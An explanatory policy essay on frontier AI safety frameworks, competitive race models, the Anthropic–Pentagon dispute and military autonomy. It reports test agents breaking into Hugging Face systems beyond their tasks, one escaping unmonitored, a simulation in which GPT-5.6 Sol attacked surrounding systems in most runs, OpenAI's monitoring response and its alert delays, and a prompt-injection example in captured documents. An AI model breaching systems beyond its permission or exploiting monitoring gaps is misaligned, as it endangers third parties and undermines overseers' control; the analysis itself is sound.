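Google DeepMind (2025) described its security levels as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply", and added that some of its own practices may exceed them. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a third-party summary, the company also aims to inform governments if one of its models reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The recommendation to the field is weaker than a promise, but alerting a government could involve an authority with power over the whole industry.

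Anthropic argues that its promises should be conditional because the risk to the public depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports a further argument, about honesty. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could force expensive safeguards or a pause. This was already a practical problem. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "increasingly difficult"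 and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Removing the pause makes it easier to admit that a model has crossed a threshold, but also gives the admission less effect.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic who pushed for the change, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might if others made no similar commitments. The writer accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on the post on the forum LessWrong called the change "massive" and said that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to be conditional, it could have written that.

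The critic has the stronger argument, because a promise is useful to competitors only if they know when it applies. Under the current clauses, a single careless developer could give OpenAI grounds to relax some requirements and release Anthropic from its commitment to match the others. The most useful part of OpenAI's clause is its duty to announce any adjustment, since outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had weakened a safeguard and could dispute the reason.

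### Break-ins during testing

The events that most changed OpenAI's practice in 2026 happened while it was testing models. That summer it gave a hacking test to a group of agents, models that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI didn't find out until a week later. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated took part. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic then discovered its own models had also breached real systems during tests.

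The failures at OpenAI had more to do with access and supervision than with release decisions. The company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol at High for cyberattacks. At that level, its framework required security controls during development but did not require most other safeguards until release or large-scale internal use.

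OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from working in research clusters on any run that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It separated its test environments more strictly from the outside world. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success, on the latest models it intended to release. It held its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

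OpenAI now requires monitoring of all such training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated detectors pass suspicious activity to more elaborate automated investigators, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. Programs do most of the monitoring, with a human on the loop. The targets allow up to an hour in total, which is much better than a week but still long enough for an agent to do a lot.

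OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. Its willingness to pay this and to delay its own products is evidence that a company can slow down while its competitors continue, but the pause was short and followed a public embarrassment, which weakens the evidence. OpenAI was also still thinking about its competitors. In eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, described a sense of urgency to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

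### Who gets which version of Astra

OpenAI was preparing to release a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. On 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" a Critical rating for Astra's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

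Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data had included the material, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. When experts had Astra examine a well-protected browser and operating system, it found unknown flaws and made working attacks from them. OpenAI reported these results itself and might gain some publicity by overstating them, but the rating also came with weeks of delay.

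OpenAI's framework required a halt at Critical until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra was at Critical and that its safeguards were adequate, so it never publicly declared a halt under that rule. It had, however, slowed parts of the work for weeks while the rating was provisional, which is arguably more cautious than the framework required. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls.

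OpenAI then offered different permissions to different people. Ordinary users get Astra trained to refuse harmful requests, with automated filters and a monitor that can stop it. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI applies a broader set of refusals to accounts that seem risky. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

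If the monitor interrupts a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, it may ask the user to review the action before continuing. If another company's software is calling the model directly, no user is available to review the action, so the task stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards may also interrupt long tasks that have nothing to do with security.

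OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave as the Hugging Face agents had, using a simulation with very hard hacking tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. This is good evidence about a kind of misconduct OpenAI had already seen, but weaker evidence about kinds it hasn't.

### Giving defenders a head start

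Repairing software and attacking it both start with finding a flaw. If defenders get a better tool first, they can repair flaws before attackers find them, and the capability is less dangerous by the time it spreads.

Suppose the maker of a web browser uses Astra to find 50 flaws in September and releases repairs in October. If attackers get an equally good model in December, those flaws will be gone from every computer that has installed the update. A hospital that updates its computers once a year will still have all 50, and the published repairs may show attackers where to look. The benefit of the head start depends on how much defenders can repair before others catch up, and competitors partly determine how long they have. If a competitor releases a similar model without restrictions in October, the browser maker's head start shrinks to a few weeks.

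Who counts as a defender also matters. Giving access only to a small, trusted group helps protect the software that group works on, but security researchers outside it get the same refusals as criminals. Anthropic likewise exempts some vetted users from its filters. Vetting reduces the risk of misuse, but attackers can compromise a trusted user's account, and a government agency that defends its own networks may also break into other people's.

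The argument for giving defenders early access is weaker for biology. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but developing a vaccine and vaccinating a population take much longer, so getting a model six months early would help vaccine researchers less. OpenAI notes that there would be "few available societal safeguards" against a new pathogen of the worst kind. Restricting which customers can use a model also doesn't stop it from acting without permission inside the company, where the Hugging Face incident began.

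### Anthropic's two exceptions

Developers can also limit how customers, even governments, use a model. In July 2025 four American AI companies, including Anthropic, signed contracts with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million each, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Anthropic's model, Claude, was already running on classified networks. In later negotiations the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons, because it did not think today's models were "reliable enough", and mass surveillance of Americans, which it called a violation of fundamental rights.

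Anthropic based the weapons exception on its judgement of current technology, so it could change its position as models improved. The exception was still stricter than Directive 3000.09.

The talks failed, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and he formally did so on 3 March. The designation lets the Pentagon keep a company's products out of its own systems and those its contractors supply. According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a summary of CNBC's reporting, it normally applies to firms tied to foreign adversaries, and the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other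 companies on its classified systems.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. He argued that because the Pentagon's suppliers are largely weapons developers, a model they can't use for that work is a risk to the supply chain. His account of the restrictions is considerably broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes, so the two sides disagree even about what the terms forbade.

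The Pentagon's better argument is that it needs models it can depend on. If a model refuses a request during an operation, people may die, and a commander can't make plans that depend on a supplier's opinion of which lawful missions are acceptable. But this is a reason to buy another model, which the Pentagon was already doing. In his assessment with Nguyen of the president's June memorandum on military AI, Horowitz asked how the United States would benefit from being deprived of one of the world's leading AI companies.

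Anthropic's refusal has a limited effect on what the armed forces do. If other suppliers accept all lawful uses, the Pentagon can still put AI in autonomous weapons, and the refusal mainly determines whose AI it uses. A developer's promise to pause alone is weaker for the same reason, because other developers can continue.

### Two statutes, two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the one made under Title 10, the body of law that governs the armed forces. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that she considered it unlawful retaliation. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the judge accepted that the Pentagon could switch to another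 supplier. But it could not use powers meant for security threats to punish a company for refusing its terms and criticising it in public.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the majority read as requiring no hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence, which was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had claimed that a potential operation would break its terms of use. The majority did not dispute Lin's reading that the Title 10 law requires a bad motive. The dissenting judge thought that both laws did.

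The majority's account of the risk could apply to almost any company that maintains its own software. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic complains of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

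Seventeen former national security officials filed a brief supporting the petition, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They stressed that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he formally made it, so the "decision came first, with rationales supplied after the fact". They also warned that no company could promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation. A think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI, Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

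On 18 November the government asked the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear Anthropic's case, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation that the appeals court upheld stands unless a court rules otherwise.

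Anthropic has survived the dispute. Harris and Cho report a surge in public use of Claude but caution among contractors. In November the company listed its shares at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A small supplier that depended on military contracts could hardly take the same risk.

### What vendors must accept

The president's June memorandum, NSPM-11, made the Pentagon's position a general rule for national security agencies. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, contracts must ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Nguyen reads the ban on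 interference as applying to changes made without the government's knowledge and approval, so a vendor could still repair a fault with permission.

Agencies are also to bring in several competing suppliers quickly, which Nguyen describes as a hedge against depending on any one of them. Having several suppliers also weakens each one's bargaining position, because an agency that dislikes one company's restrictions can turn to another.

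The ban on remote interference makes sense for security, because an adversary who broke into a vendor's systems could use the vendor's off switch. But the safeguards OpenAI built for Astra depend on the company being able to monitor and stop the model. If the Pentagon bought Astra on the memorandum's terms, OpenAI could presumably not do either, and the government would have to run the monitor itself or do without one. The agency, which knows the mission best, would then be responsible for stopping a model that its developer understands better. The GAO found that Pentagon project officials were uncertain about monitoring, which gives some reason to doubt that agencies are ready for this.

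## Why does racing a rival lead developers and states to accept more risk?

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote clauses about competitors into their policies because a careful developer can fall behind a careless one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, analyzes how that pressure affects caution when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

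Each team has a fixed ability to build AI and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent, however careful the other teams were.

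In the model, a team that builds a working AI gains 1, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. Enmity is how much less than 1 a team gets when another team succeeds instead. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the model and suggested that enmity might be high because the competitors are already bitter rivals or because the technology would give the winner a great deal of power. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks in building the atomic bomb if it had been racing Britain instead of Germany.

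### A lead of 0.2

Suppose team A's ability exceeds team B's by 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and both teams know this. If A chose a safety level of 0.6, its AI would work 60 percent of the time, and B could win with any safety level below 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to B, while losing would be worth only 0.3, because B values A's success at half its own. B would therefore choose the lower safety level and win, so A has to go below 0.6 to stay ahead.

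A can set its safety level at 0.4 and still win. To beat A, B would have to go below 0.2, and winning at that level would be worth less than 0.2 to B. Letting A win is worth 0.2 to B, because it gives B a 40 percent chance of an outcome it values at 0.5. So B gains nothing by cutting safety further. A doesn't gain by cutting further either, because it is already winning and would only add to its own risk. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

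The leader's safety therefore equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this rule, and Emery-Xu and colleagues arrive at it as a limiting case of their model. They set B's safety at 0.2, which keeps B close enough to overtake A if A slows down.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 60 percent. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the leader's safety to 0.8 and cuts the risk to 20 percent. Doubling the enmity to 1 instead raises the risk to 80 percent. At a given level of enmity, the risk depends only on the gap between the teams, so two brilliant teams that are evenly matched are as dangerous as two evenly matched mediocre ones.

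Both teams would do better than in the equilibrium if A took every precaution and B let it win. A would get 1 instead of 0.4, and B would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But B could then win with a safety level just under 0.8, which is worth more to it than 0.5, so B would not keep a bare promise not to overtake A.

### The danger of knowing the other's position

Teams seldom know exactly how strong their competitors are. In the model, ignorance can make them safer.

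Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and abilities that can fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If each knows only its own ability, its best choice is a safety level of half that ability. With abilities of 1.8 and 1.7, the stronger team chooses 0.9 and wins with a 10 percent risk of disaster. If each can also see the other's ability, the stronger team chooses a safety level equal to its lead, which is only 0.1, and the risk rises to 90 percent.

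Knowing each other's abilities can make teams safer when those abilities are far apart. With abilities of 1.2 and 0.2, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.6 if it knows only its own ability, but can choose complete safety once both know the gap. Averaged over all possible pairs, however, the paper's formulas give a 33 percent risk when teams know only their own ability and 42 percent when they also know each other's. If teams don't know even their own ability, the risk is zero, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead gains too little by cutting corners.

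These figures depend on the model's settings. Armstrong and colleagues find that openness can be safer than secrecy when enmity is low and ability matters little. Adding teams usually raises the risk. When everyone's ability is known, going from two teams to five raises the 42 percent risk to 67 percent.

In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck through "decisiveness", a measure of how much a better score improves the odds of winning. At a decisiveness of 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65 percent of the time, and at 60 it almost always wins. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because states are more tempted to cut corners when doing so reliably leads to victory.

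Luck also changes how information affects risk. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9, openness was more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness exceeded about 6. Below that, where luck mattered more, a state gained less by undercutting a close rival on safety, and openness still let a state that was far behind stop trying.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness rose during the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing fission results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the work would take, and they spent heavily to finish it. They tested the bomb in 1945 even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

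If adding computing power reliably makes AI models better, the AI race is probably fairly decisive too. In another variation, either side's tests can cause a disaster, not only the winner's. Each side then does less for safety, because it bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit. This variation also fits AI, since all developers test and release models, whoever is ahead.

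### When the danger itself slows them down

The teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, but real companies can watch each other and adjust their speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do this. Each firm can develop AI at full speed or match the pace of safety research, which advances at a steady, slower rate. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

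Suppose that racing raises a firm's profits by 2 percent a month, that a racing rival lowers them by 1 percent, and that safety research moves at half the top speed. In the simplest version of the model, the risk of disaster is the same no matter how far the firms run ahead of safety research. If both firms race, each grows half a percentage point a month faster than if both pace, so both race when the risk is below 0.5 percent a month. A firm that races while its rival paces gains a full percentage point a month, so racing is a bad idea whatever the rival does only if the risk is above 1 percent a month. Between 0.5 and 1 percent, racing and pacing can both be stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

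Fudenberg and Koh therefore show that competitors can restrain themselves without a government or a treaty if they are frightened enough. But the firms in their model care only about their own profits. In the example, they would race at a risk of 0.4 percent a month, or nearly 5 percent a year, which the public might view very differently.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy is harmful, unlike in many of Armstrong's cases. If a firm can develop a model in private for months before releasing it, a firm that cheats can build a long lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, restraint survives only if that delay is short. Such delays do occur, since one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. The two results are compatible because Armstrong's teams can use information only to judge how many corners to cut, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to check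 that the other is keeping to the slower pace.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds up AI companies. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4 percent.

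The companies go so fast because each wants to arrive first and each counts only the damage its speed does to itself, although a catastrophe would destroy them all. The desire to arrive first explains about 65 percent of the difference in risk on Gan's average, or 44 percent if racing carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent.

These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into making models more capable, and set the strength of competition in the model to match. The comparison is more informative than any single figure, and it applies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no speed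 limit, so in Gan's model it does not change the incentive to hurry.

### What people did in an experimental race

Few researchers have tested these ideas on people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player a step and a half and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

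The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns among the 338 players. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development right after their opponent did.

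The finding in the paper's title is less certain. The increase in caution among players who were ahead was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The pattern was also found after the main predictions had failed, so it needs a new experiment to confirm it. An unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, so the study doesn't show how people behave when their haste endangers everyone.

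### Safety that helps a team win

Armstrong's model treats every precaution as a delay. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that developers may have to make their AI safe in some respects for it to work in the real world. The Americans all but stopped using the Patriot missile system in Iraq after it hit friendly aircraft, which supports this objection.

But buyers reward only the safety they can notice. A programmer will drop a coding assistant that deletes files, but can't easily tell whether its maker has protected the underlying AI model against theft, or whether the assistant would help a stranger build a biological weapon. For rare and severe harms, which are the ones the race model is about, precautions therefore still mostly put a developer at a competitive disadvantage.

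The assumption of a single prize may be weaker. If coming second is nearly as good as coming first, enmity is low, and at an enmity of 0.2 a lead of 0.2 allows complete safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that even bitter rivals would cut many corners to develop the next fighter jet, because losing that race would do them little harm. Losing an AI race could matter just as little if spies or published research quickly erase every lead. Gan finds that if companies published all their findings immediately, none could get ahead and they would slow to the coordinated pace, but concedes that actual releases are late and incomplete, and reach foreign rivals too.

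Paul Scharre thinks armed forces may also be competing more to adopt AI than to invent it, which fits his complaint about slow purchasing. An army can buy or copy much of the software, so the advantage goes to the one that trains its crews and changes its procedures soonest. Rushing then means fielding a weapon before testing it properly. The army's own soldiers would often be the victims, which should make commanders more careful than a company that shares the damage with the whole world. But the players in the experiment took plenty of risks that fell only on themselves.

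Most of these models also probably make racing look too safe, because they fix the rate at which racers learn to make AI safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two countries, lists this assumption among its limitations, and Fudenberg and Koh make it too. If racers move people and computers out of safety research, that research slows down just as the danger grows.

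### Is anyone racing?

Commercial developers plainly compete, but it is much less clear whether the United States and China are racing each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes ordinary competition from a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

American officials often describe AI development as a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

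Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is behaving, at least in public, as though the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world. They also see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom they quote, says the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from it. American policy has been inconsistent as well. Washington has let China buy Nvidia's H200 chips under certain conditions, which a government convinced that the winner would dominate the world would hardly do.

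The evidence about China is weaker than that about the United States, because a secret programme would leave few public traces. Soviet scientists, for example, developed biological weapons in closed cities that most maps omitted. An argument can also be right even if a company profits from it. Still, the burden of proof is on those who claim that China is racing to superintelligence, and they have produced little evidence.

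One side can race without a competitor if it believes it has one. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets would soon have hundreds. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the Americans had more than a thousand. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the episode to show how a state takes more risks when it wrongly thinks it is behind, though missile counts are weak evidence about precautions. China, too, may start racing in AI if it concludes that the Americans already are.

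### The case for staying ahead

People who favour racing argue that if one side holds back, a less careful rival will take the lead. In the formal version of this argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country that pauses alone to make its AI safer loses security relative to an opponent that keeps going, so both keep going. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, but disputes it.

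A more ambitious argument for racing is that it makes safety possible. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it when safety required more time. Armstrong's model partly supports him, because a leader with twice the lead takes much less risk. But teams in the model cannot increase their lead in ability by hurrying, and cutting corners reduces the safety that the lead was supposed to provide. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China not to launch a preventive attack and the American government to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

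In the two-team example, a leader that slows down alone can lower or raise the risk of disaster, depending on how its rival responds. Suppose the lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and the leader takes every precaution. The rival can now win with a safety level just under 0.8. If it notices this and cuts safety no further than it must, the risk of disaster drops from 60 percent to about 20. The leader loses the race but is no worse off, because a disaster-free win by its rival is worth half as much to it as its own would have been, but is twice as likely. If the rival doesn't notice and keeps its planned safety level of 0.2, it wins with an 80 percent risk of disaster, which is higher than if the leader had not slowed down.

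The advocates are therefore right when the rival can't see the restraint or wouldn't respond to it. They are also right, from the leader's point of view, when enmity is 1, because the leader then gets nothing from a rival's success even if the world is safer. Much of the argument about racing is about how high enmity is. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials who can't accept falling behind might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control". Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be bad but survivable should refuse that risk.

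In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing is a firm's best choice whatever its rival does only when the danger is low enough. At intermediate levels of danger, each firm will pace itself if it trusts the other to do the same. Gan finds that when one company slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than it would if the same limit applied to all of them.

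## Does an adversary's presence argue for more autonomy or for less?

A rival can push an army or a company into taking risks just by being close behind. An adversary attacks the system itself, which gives reasons both for and against autonomy. Missiles and malicious software can arrive faster than a person can respond, and jamming can cut a weapon off from its operator, so there is good reason to let machines act alone. But an enemy can also feed machines false information, and those operating alone will act on it.

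### Too fast and too many

Some attacks leave no time for a person to approve each response. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who has worked with the US Army's Patriot missile batteries for more than 35 years, has grown less optimistic about automated weapons. But in *Patriot Wars* he still thinks that intercepting a ballistic missile is too quick and complex for a person to direct, and that a large salvo could overwhelm operators who tried to approve every shot. The Pentagon's exemption for defences against saturation attacks follows the same reasoning.

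The same lack of time explains why the Patriot played no further part in the 2003 invasion of Iraq after its second friendly-fire accident. The US Air Force barred batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence, and ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a crew to get that approval. The rule made friendly pilots safer but left troops on the ground more exposed. Hawley considers it lucky that there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

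Large numbers can be a problem even when each attacker is slow. According to CSIS, Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, or roughly 170 a day. Attackers run short of people too. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from March 2025, describes a Ukrainian attack near Lyptsi in December 2024 that used dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. The machines faced the danger in place of soldiers, but people still steered them remotely, so an army that wants many more robots will need each operator to handle several.

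### Drones that lose their pilots

Ukrainian engineers have responded to Russian jamming with terminal guidance, software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight (the final 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*).

CSIS reported that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, so a unit could destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell, and a strike can count as successful if the drone lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

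The hit rate without AI is also uncertain. The Christian Science Monitor cited a Ukrainian official who told Reuters in July 2024 that most units were hitting their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time, and that only new pilots fell as low as 10 percent. The official expected AI to raise the rate to around 80 percent. At those rates, AI would roughly double an experienced unit's hits, and most of the larger gain would go to new pilots.

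Even the smaller gain would be worth having, and Ukrainian forces have acted as if it is real. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot says a strike on what seemed to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away would have been impossible without AI. The website Trench Art reports that such software spread to short-range drones in 2025 and to longer-range, fixed-wing ones in 2026.

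Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones in all. By September 2026 it had used more than 10,000 of a single type, the American-made Hornet, in three months, according to *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). Most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting, according to one unnamed defence source.

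This evidence supports letting software steer a drone, which is different from letting it choose a target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes a Russian drone, the Tyuvik, that strikes by itself only after an operator has picked the target. Such a drone would probably count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. The Hornet, which can fly more than 200 kilometres, is harder to classify. Rozouvan cites a description of its optical system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously, but she doesn't report who selects the targets.

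Some drones can withstand jamming without being autonomous. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which a jammer can't block and which keeps the pilot in control, although the cable limits where the drone can go. A jammed drone without a cable has no human supervising it, so its owner must decide before launch whether it should continue or abandon the attack.

### Ways to fool a machine

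Spoofing means sending a sensor a false signal that it accepts as genuine, such as a wrong satellite position. A decoy is a physical fake, such as an inflatable tank. People fall for these too, and CSIS reports that recognition software can counter some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. But the software needs a constant supply of new battlefield images because the enemy keeps changing its methods. A soldier who hears that the Russians have started hanging nets over their lorries can adjust at once, while a drone may keep missing the lorries until someone retrains its software.

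An adversary could also attack a system through its training images. Ukrainian companies train small models on small sets of images, some from social media, so that they can update the models quickly and run them on cheap chips. To make such a model classify a certain vehicle as harmless, an enemy would need fewer doctored pictures than with a large set.

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an adversary hides instructions in the material a model is given. The model receives both its real instructions and that material as text, and can't reliably tell them apart. Suppose an officer asks a model to summarise captured documents, and one of them tells the model not to mention a certain bridge. If the model can only write summaries, the officer gets a misleading summary and may notice. If it can also assign drones to targets, the enemy has gained some influence over the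 drones. The harm from a hidden instruction therefore depends on the model's tools and autonomy as well as on how easily it is fooled.

Copies of the same software also share the same faults, so a trick that fools one copy may fool twenty, whereas twenty human sentries would probably not all fall for it. After the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter in December 2024, the Navy found a software problem in how its ships identified friendly aircraft. An officer called the problem "across the board", according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the ships' shared Aegis system. An enemy who had found the problem first could have exploited it against many ships at once.

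In his essay for CNAS, Scharre warns of deceptive attacks but gives no figures for how often they succeed.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

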